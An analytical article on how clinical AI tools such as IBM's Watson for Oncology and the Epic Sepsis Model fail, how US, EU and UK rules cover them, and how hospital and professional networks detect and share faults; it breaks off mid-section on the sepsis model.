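# Informal professional networks as a layer of oversight for deployed clinical AI

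## What regulators leave to the professions

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to inform or document patient care. Hospitals use it to predict which patients will get worse, read scans, draft notes and answer clinicians' questions. Government agencies examine some of these products before vendors sell them, but monitor how they perform afterward much less closely. Much of the checking therefore falls to people with no official mandate: doctors and nurses who compare experiences, staff who maintain hospital software, medical specialty societies, and nonprofits that collect safety reports. They form professional networks to exchange knowledge about AI tools, with no legal duty to take part or power to punish anyone. How much these networks need to catch depends on what can go wrong with the tools and how much of that the law already covers.

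### The tools and how they fail

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) divides healthcare AI into three groups. Predictive scores estimate a patient's risk of events such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or hospital readmission. Hospitals often build these scores themselves, and often no regulator reviews them. Diagnostic AI reads images such as X-rays and ultrasound, and regulators treat it as a medical device. Generative AI produces text. It includes AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note, and chatbots that answer clinical questions. Many of these tools are general-purpose products that no health regulator has cleared.

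Hospital safety staff also report encountering the unregulated groups most often. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. Of these, 37% had encountered AI scribes, 31% decision support built into the electronic health record, and 31% chatbots (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). The survey is small, and radiologists would presumably report encountering imaging AI more often.

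Any of these tools can produce a wrong output. A scribe may hallucinate, recording a symptom the patient never mentioned. A tool can also perform poorly on local patients because it was trained on different ones. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point to sepsis and risk models that were trained on skewed historical data and may underestimate risk in non-white patients, who then get fewer alerts and are treated later. They add that differences between rural and urban patients, or between types of insurance, can cause the same problem. Performance may also change after installation, which is called drift.

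The remaining failure is that users may come to rely on the tool too much. Joyce and colleagues attribute this partly to the authoritative tone of language models, which stays the same however uncertain the answer is. The usual remedy is to have a clinician approve each output, and Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. He doubts that it works. In his example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means extra documentation, a worried patient to reassure, and legal exposure if the AI turns out to be right. A busy doctor therefore has a strong incentive to accept the flag, so requiring a clinician's approval offers less protection than it seems to.

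### Measuring a tool's accuracy

In an invented example, a hospital runs a sepsis alert tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. The tool flags 120 patients, and 30 of those have sepsis. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, which here is 30 of 50, or 60%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 30 of 120, or 25%. The tool therefore misses 20 cases, and three in four of its alerts are false.

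Suppose a second hospital installs the same tool, and only 10 of its 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The tool still catches 60% of them, or 6 patients, and still flags a little over 9% of the patients without sepsis, or about 94 people. Now only 6 alerts in 100 are correct, although the software is identical. A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's published accuracy figures about how well the tool will work there, so informaticians urge *local validation*, meaning a test on the hospital's own patients before or after the tool goes into use.

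*Drift* is a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, equipment, practice or software change. Suppose the first hospital's laboratory starts filing a blood test under a new code, and the model stops picking it up. Of the next 1,000 patients, 50 again have sepsis and the tool again flags 120, but only 20 of those flagged have it. Sensitivity has fallen to 40% and positive predictive value to about 17%. The tool misses ten more patients with sepsis than before, but staff see the same number of alerts. Missed cases don't appear on screen, so someone has to go back through the records to count them.

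### What US law covers

Joyce and colleagues describe American oversight as fragmented and often confusing. It is divided among the FDA, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the HHS Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC).

The FDA has authority over software that counts as a medical device. It reviews such software before sale and reviews some later changes, and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to it. But Congress took part of the field away from the agency in 2016, when it excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The law firm Covington lists the conditions in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). To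 escape device regulation, software must meet all four:

- It does not analyze a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or similar instrument.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

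An AI that reads CT scans fails the first condition and is a device. A sepsis alert is harder to classify. The FDA's position is that a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is urgent, so many sepsis alerts should count as devices. In practice, hospitals use many predictive scores that the FDA has never reviewed. The agency's guidance is its interpretation of the law and is not binding, so hospital practice can differ from it.

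AI scribes are mostly subject to even less regulation. The FDA has indicated in the past that software that helps with clinical documentation is administrative support, and Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside federal regulation entirely.

The FDA revised its decision support guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29 (FDA, 2026). Covington analyzed the January 6 text. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which was likely to be a device under the 2022 guidance because the FDA expected a list of options. The agency now says it will use "enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate, meaning it will not pursue the vendor even though the product may legally be a device. It extended the same leniency to some software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary and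 a proposed diagnosis, if the software does not analyze the image itself. Urgent decisions remain a ground for regulation, though the FDA moved them from the third condition to the fourth.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's guidance changes. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a lean toward deregulation, including enforcement discretion for certain prediction software, while Covington sees no fundamental shift. Both seem right. The FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute, but it will police less of the borderline software, and because it did not define "clinically appropriate", vendors make that judgment first. The agency offered almost no guidance specific to AI. Covington points out that the document does not address how products that use AI can meet the four conditions, or how the FDA will treat chatbots for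 clinicians.

### The duty to disclose facts about predictive models

ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. According to National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use it. Conditions of certification therefore apply to the software used in nearly every US hospital.

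From January 2025 one of those conditions applied to AI. Developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to manage the tool's risks and give users 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarizes these attributes: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed in validation, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. People in the field called the disclosure a "model card", and the California Attorney General's Office (2026), in a letter to ONC, likened it to a nutrition label. ONC was keen on the idea at the time, and in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) it encouraged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

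On October 26, 2026, ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both the model card disclosure requirement and the risk management requirement. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It dropped only 14, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but it kept its plan to remove model cards. Pennic adds that developers will no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, a date confirmed in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

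ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS estimated that HTI-5 as a whole would save $1.55 billion. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside. Like some commenters, however, it holds that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor software.

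That reply is persuasive, but it is easy to overrate the hospitals' loss. ONC never set a minimum level of performance, and a vendor's own validation figures could not have revealed poor fit or drift at a particular site. The cards did provide a baseline for judging local results. A hospital can still write the 31 facts into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises. Large academic centers will probably manage that, but smaller hospitals have less bargaining power and fewer people who know what to ask for. Joyce and colleagues already worry that a shortage of AI expertise will widen the gap between rich and poor health systems.

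For predictive tools outside the FDA's reach, the nondiscrimination rule is the main remaining federal protection. It deals with unequal treatment of patients, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone would not obviously violate it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law exempts fewer tools from device regulation than American law does. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. Software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions about individual patients generally counts as a medical device, and much of it needs approval from an independent certifier called a notified body. Hospitals that build software for their own use face lighter conditions. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such approval, including a duty on hospitals to monitor the systems they use, but the European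 Commission has since proposed to lighten the Act's application to medical devices. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices, and the National Health Service in England has its own safety standards, which require both the manufacturer and the hospital to document the risks of health software. NHS England's 2025 guidance on scribes also treats a tool that summarizes consultations with generative AI as a likely medical device, whereas American practice mostly treats it as administrative software. But approval before sale does not show how a tool performs on a particular hospital's patients, so European clinicians have much the same checking to do as American ones.

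### What informal oversight means

"Informal" here refers to legal standing, not the quality of the work. The work ranges from a message between two colleagues about an odd alert to a registry that a specialty society, such as the American College of Radiology, runs with data from many hospitals. Tests that a hospital's informatics team runs and publishes fall in between. These teams, which often include clinicians, configure, test and maintain clinical software. A registry may have contracts, statisticians and a budget, but no hospital has to join it, and the society cannot fine a vendor or recall a product. Patient safety organizations, which collect safety reports from care providers, are a borderline case. The federal government lists them and federal law protects the reports' confidentiality, but providers choose whether to report.

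A professional network can ask a vendor for figures on its AI's decisions, but the vendor can decline. A recent Medicare program gives some idea of what such voluntary bodies lack. In six states, Medicare is testing AI in prior authorization, the approval a provider must obtain before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%. This information is public because a government agency kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

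Within those limits, the networks share information about failures so that one hospital can learn from another's bad experience. They also set norms, for instance on what a hospital should test before it switches a tool on. And they vet tools by running them on real patients or by examining the evidence vendors offer.

Protecting patients this way takes four steps: noticing a fault, tracing it to the AI, telling other users, and acting on the news. Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital with the laboratory change realizes that two patients developed sepsis this month without an alert. Noticing this takes some luck, since a missing alert attracts no attention. Joyce and colleagues observe that patients and families are often the first to detect harm in ordinary care, but most clinical AI is invisible to them. Published cases are limited to those that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how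 many others there were.

Someone then has to trace the problem the nurse suspects to the model. The cause might instead be a late blood test or an alert that a colleague dismissed. Staff do not always know that software contains AI, and vendors update their products often, so staff may name the wrong cause in safety reports or never mention the tool. In this hospital, the informatics team would have to compare several months of alerts and diagnoses to find the new laboratory code.

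Other hospitals with the same tool may have made the same laboratory change, and they benefit only if they hear about it. According to Pennic's August 2026 account of ECRI's work, the industry has no central, healthcare-specific system for tracking wrong AI outputs, so hospitals learn of problems through journal articles, conference talks, email lists or friends. Federal certification rules do limit vendors' ability to silence customers who want to discuss safety problems.

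Professional networks' lack of legal power matters most when a problem has to be fixed. A hospital can fix its own data feed, change the threshold at which an alert fires, or turn the tool off. But if the fault is in the model, usually only the vendor can retrain it, and a network can press the vendor only through argument, publicity and its members' choices about what to buy.

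## Watson for Oncology: doctors' doubts that stayed private

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM's Watson system became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the company then tried to build a medical business on it. In 2012, IBM arranged for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train a cancer version, which it began selling around 2014. According to Low (2018), IBM had spent almost $5 billion on health-related acquisitions since 2015.

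Faults in Watson's advice should have been easier to notice than a sepsis alert that fails to fire, because the advice appeared on a screen, usually in front of an oncologist who already had a treatment in mind. Doctors did notice bad advice, and some told IBM so bluntly. Other hospitals learned of it mainly from two investigations by the health news outlet STAT.

### How it worked and who bought it

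A nurse or doctor typed in the patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into three tiers: recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which reprints STAT's first investigation from September 2017, reports that Sloan Kettering doctors decided which treatments belonged in which tier. The program searched the literature only for supporting material, but because it attached journal articles to its advice, some users assumed that the advice itself came from the world's literature. STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers work on bladder cancer. The doctors had little evidence about patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but they still had to choose a color.

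The doctors taught the program through example cases. In 2014 these came from real patients' records, but IBM later switched to "synthetic" cases, in which the doctors and engineers invented the patients. STAT's second investigation, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), includes Sloan Kettering's explanation that old records do not always reflect the newest standards of care and that invented cases can cover more treatment options. That is a fair argument, and some outside experts told STAT that the method could work if the cases resembled real patients. But IBM used few cases. As of July 2017 it had used 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. Meanwhile, IBM executives were telling customers that the advice was based on data from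 real patients.

IBM did not have to run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology in the United States or South Korea. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, at $200 to $1,000 per patient. Only two American hospitals had adopted it, and IBM did better in India and Southeast Asia, where specialists' time is scarce. The lead oncologist at Manipal Hospitals in India told STAT that for every case the experts had time to discuss, there were five they did not. A hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida later told IBM that the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing.

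### What the user hospitals published

Hospitals tested Watson mainly by measuring *concordance*, or how often its recommendation matched the treatment that local doctors chose. They usually compared its recommendations with those of a tumor board, a regular meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a plan for each patient. Researchers typically entered data into Watson for patients the board had already discussed, then counted the matches.

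The best-known study came from Manipal, a hospital that had recently adopted Watson, as ecancer reported. Its staff ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson and compared the results with the decisions of a board of 12 to 15 oncologists. They first announced 90% agreement, and the later published figure was 93%. The board's choice was in Watson's top tier in only 62% of cases. In another 31%, Watson had listed it only for consideration.

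Agreement between clinicians and Watson is much higher when it counts Watson's top two tiers of recommendations instead of only the top one. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, reviewed 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea. Clinicians' choices matched Watson's top tier in 41.5% of cases and one of its top two tiers in 87.7%. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) found that, of 1,738 cases in seven studies with full data, 55% matched the top tier and 84% matched one of the top two.

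Results also varied widely by country and cancer. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson from five countries. A selection of their figures:

| Country | Cancer | Patients | Top tier | Top two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
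| China | Colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 322 | 73% | 87% |
| China | Stomach | 235 | 43% | 55% |

The highest and lowest agreement rates come from small groups of patients. In one Chinese study, Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' in 23 of 24 ovarian cancer cases but only 5 of 42 stomach cancer cases.

Many of the mismatches between Watson's recommendations and doctors' choices had little to do with the quality of the advice. Some drugs Watson recommended were not sold in China, and others were too expensive for patients whose insurance did not cover them. But some mismatches did involve the advice itself. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, where Watson and the doctors agreed 56% of the time, doctors attributed a third of the mismatches to Watson's departures from the guidelines of the National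 Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body. Watson was supposed to incorporate those guidelines.

One South Korean result looks like drift. Agreement between Watson and doctors on treatment for metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64% to 20% after the national insurer began paying for newer biologic drugs. Doctors switched to those drugs, while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy.

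### Why agreement proves little

The rate at which Watson and a tumor board agree does not show whether either is right. Both may choose the wrong treatment, and they can differ because Watson made a dangerous mistake, because the doctors made one, or because a drug is unavailable. The rate also gives every mismatch the same weight. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese patient who had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which the doctors feared would make the tuberculosis spread and kill the patient, so they treated the infection first. This counts as one disagreement, the same as a preference between two equivalent drugs.

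A study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand came closer to testing quality. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) formed 313 pairs of treatments, each with one that Watson recommended and one that the hospital had given. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs, which the researchers did not examine further. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment was Watson's. The panel rejected Watson's treatment in 75 pairs and the hospital's in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both treatments.

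In a study that IBM paid for, Watson's option was unacceptable in at least 24% of all pairs. The hospital's own treatment was unacceptable in at least 15%, so local decisions are an unreliable standard of correctness. The panel never saw the pairs in which both treatments were the same, so it could not catch a mistake that Watson and the doctors shared. "Unacceptable" meant contrary to the hospital's practice when the panel met in 2019, so some of these treatments were probably just out of date.

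None of this measures whether patients did better. In one Chinese study, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the rest. The advice may not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues, discussing a similar result for colorectal cancer, point out that patients with advanced disease die sooner and that their doctors agree with Watson less often, so patients whose treatment matched its advice would live longer even if the advice had no effect.

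Watson could help patients only by changing a doctor's mind for the better, and most of the studies did not measure that. An American study of 88 breast cancer cases did measure whether doctors changed their minds. Blood cancer specialists chose a treatment Watson endorsed 61% of the time without its advice and 89% of the time with it. Breast cancer specialists did so 81% of the time either way. The doctors with less expertise in breast cancer were more easily swayed, so whether Watson helped or endangered their patients depended on how sound its advice was.

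IBM nevertheless promoted Watson on its blog by claiming it "agrees" with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases. But Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, acknowledged in *Study*, a Fierce Biotech news report on the Manipal results, that the research was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right. He still thought the 90% figure validated the system as useful.

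### What customers told IBM

By the summer of 2017 Norden was much more critical in private. That June and July he gave two slide presentations that circulated widely among the division's managers, and STAT obtained parts of them. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden blamed the small number of training cases, which IBM had chosen without statistical advice, and Sloan Kettering's departures from NCCN guidelines. He also wrote that the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company or seriously damage its business.

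His example of unsafe advice involved a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries the strongest type of US warning because it can cause fatal bleeding. The Thai panel later rejected a Watson recommendation that included the same drug, partly because of the bleeding risk. That study appeared in 2021, more than three years after Norden's slides.

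Customers criticized Watson harshly in private. A doctor at Jupiter crudely called the product worthless and told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." Yet when reporters visited Jupiter in June 2017, its doctors were polite about Watson. One called a recommendation "fine", and another described the service as a "worldwide consultation". That month, the head of Watson Health told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the product away.

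IBM replied that it had improved Watson using client feedback and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the past year. It also told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". The slides were a year old, so the objection about timeliness has some force. Sloan Kettering said that the criticism reflected a robust development process and that treatment decisions ultimately belonged to the physician. It believed that the bleeding patient came from IBM's system testing and was not a real person. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) applied this explanation to all the unsafe recommendations, but the statement STAT printed covers only that case.

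It is unknown whether Watson harmed anyone. STAT found no mention of harmed patients in the slides. Fortune reported that no patients were harmed, which is a stronger claim than STAT's reporting supports. Harm would have been hard to detect because many cancer patients die or suffer serious side effects even with the right treatment. Detecting it would have required comparing patients whose doctors followed Watson with similar patients whose doctors did not. As of September 2017, IBM had not completed any study of Watson's effect on patients.

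### How far the news travelled

Of the four steps, noticing went well, at least in hospitals with experienced oncologists. A hospital without any could hardly have second-guessed the advice.

Doctors knew that a bad recommendation came from Watson, but usually not why Watson had made it. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a chemotherapy drug for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that Watson supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had. He could not find out why. Norden attributed such recommendations to Watson's training, which used a small number of invented cases and one or two trainers per cancer. Doctors could not have worked this out without information that IBM held and had misdescribed to its customers.

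The third step, telling other users, mostly failed. Hospitals sent their complaints to IBM, so the company could see the pattern, but each customer saw only its own cases. Published studies reported low agreement for some cancers, but a reader could attribute that to local drug prices. According to the story in Scientific American, the only studies available by September 2017 were conference abstracts, and in all but one the researchers were paying customers, had IBM staff as co-authors, or both. Hospitals that had advertised Watson had their own reputations to protect, and confidentiality terms in vendors' contracts may have kept some doctors quiet.

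Before deciding whether to buy Watson, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried it on 31 cases. They agreed with it in about a third and turned it down. They thought it relied too heavily on American studies. Informaticians recommend this kind of local validation, and it protected the hospital's patients, but other buyers missed the result, which was still unpublished when STAT reported it.

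### Did hospitals leave because of the advice?

Cost and lack of use may explain the product's decline better than safety concerns do. Besides the fee, hospitals sometimes paid for consultants, and linking Watson to their medical records was expensive. Hospitals without that link needed staff to type in the data, which took a nurse at Jupiter about 90 minutes a week. Specialists often got advice they already knew. The manager of Bumrungrad's Watson program said doctors saw little point in teaching it their own guidelines and then getting them back as advice. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved a separate Watson project after spending more than $60 million, amid internal allegations of overspending and delays.

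The timing also makes safety less likely to be the main reason. In July 2018, ten months after STAT's first story, IBM said that 230 hospitals were using the product. That count may not be comparable with the earlier figure of 50, but it doesn't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

Still, cost and quality are hard to separate. Watson was redundant where it agreed with the specialists, and they often did not trust it where it differed, so hospitals got little for the fee either way. Rigshospitalet is the clearest case of a hospital that rejected Watson for its advice, and it objected because the advice fit local practice poorly, not because it was dangerous. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) recounts that IBM sold Watson Health in 2022 to a private equity firm, which absorbed the oncology system. The doctors'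 warnings may have hastened that sale by hurting Watson's reputation, but cost and limited usefulness are stronger explanations.

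## Hospital teams test the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Since about 2017 it has offered them the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hospital researchers counted the model's misses and false alarms and published the results, whereas oncologists had complained about Watson mostly to IBM. Epic later rebuilt the model, more than five years after its first documented use, and in 2025 over a hundred organizations were still running the original.

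### A score inside the health record

Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model is a penalized logistic regression. It adds up weighted facts about a patient, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

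The model spread quickly, partly because it came with the record system, so hospitals did not have to buy a separate product or connect it to their data. Hospitals also had a reason to want it, since federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used it.

Customers could read about the model on UserWeb, Epic's private customer website. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an Epic representative said that the site carried accuracy measurements and information on training, and that administrators could see the full formula on their own systems. Outside researchers could not look up this information, and the accuracy figures came from Epic or from studies it had done with customers. Epic also holds an annual users' group meeting and hosts online forums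 where staff from different hospitals can compare notes. These are private too, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers had doubts before anyone published.

Epic's documents and related studies reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. AUC summarizes performance across all possible alert thresholds.

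An early public test came from Colorado. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) studied 8,206 hospitalizations at five hospitals between June and October 2017. The team, which included an Epic employee, found an AUC of 0.73 for the model, compared with 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used, and concluded that the model was moderately accurate.

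They also found that the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in emergency departments, which the researchers said might explain some of the delay. But an early warning is of limited use once the doctor has begun to investigate, and this was a public hint of that problem two years before the model became controversial.

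### The Michigan study

Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's health system. The health system had a license for Epic's model, and Singh became curious about how little vendors disclosed about their tools. In June 2021, Singh's team published its test of the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 and used an alert threshold of 6.

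The published totals are enough to work out the rest of this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

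The researchers also asked how often the model could have helped. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient got them before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, or 7% of all those with sepsis. That percentage slightly understates the model's usefulness, because most of the other patients were already getting prompt treatment. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. In total, roughly 870 patients did not get timely antibiotics, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

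None of this shows that the model harmed anyone. When it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the model, unless staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. False alarms are a more definite problem, because each one takes a clinician's time and makes the next alert easier to ignore.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic told reporters that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Doctors and nurses on ordinary wards, it said, should use a higher threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms.

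This is true, but the model's AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The threshold was also within the range Epic recommended, and Singh said many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Raising it would have made the model miss more cases, when it was already missing two-thirds of them.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's arose because they defined sepsis differently. Doctors often cannot be sure whether a patient has sepsis, and no test is definitive. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis.

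The Michigan team instead used surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a second definition that combined diagnostic codes with signs of inflammation and organ failure. It also excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis rather than its calculations. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," said Singh, who thought Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

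*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system. There were 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, 3,881 under the CDC's definition and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions can therefore both report honest figures that differ widely. Singh still has the stronger argument, because a hospital buys an early warning system to learn of problems before its doctors notice them.

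Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Sound evidence about deaths is more useful than an AUC. But Dutta and colleagues could find only one study that suggested this model improves outcomes, a before-and-after comparison that Cull and colleagues published in 2023. It reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after the alerts began. The researchers identified sepsis patients by billing code, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find more mild cases. Those patients are less likely to die, so the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives.

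### Too many alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, before Michigan had published anything about the model, its nurses reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital switched the alerts off. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses were right. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, across four systems:

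| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert that day | 9% | 21% |

Canceled surgeries explain part of the change in the last row. Patients having planned operations are mostly at low risk of sepsis, so without them a larger share of the remaining patients set off alerts. But their absence cannot explain why the number of alerts rose by 43% while the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The patients who arrived during the first wave were sicker and scored higher. Two weeks later the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day.

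Singh and others discuss this episode as an example of drift, which they call "dataset shift". The model may have drifted, but the researchers counted alerts and did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts could have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections and had few staff to spare. The episode is good evidence that nurses can notice a sudden change in a tool's behavior, but weaker evidence that the model had drifted.

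News of such problems can spread slowly. Michigan acted within weeks, but the 24-hospital comparison appeared in November 2021, long after the first wave. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the rise in sepsis scores seemed to have been common around the country. Each hospital could have seen its own rise just by counting its alerts, but someone had to pool the counts to see that other hospitals had the same problem. Radiologists now do this routinely for some imaging tools.

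### Was the model following the doctors?

The Colorado team had found that alerts tended to come after doctors ordered a lactate test. Another Michigan group thought the model might be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and examined this directly in a study published in February 2024. A doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the health record, the model uses them as data, and the score rises. The model then looks accurate even though its score gives the doctor no new information.

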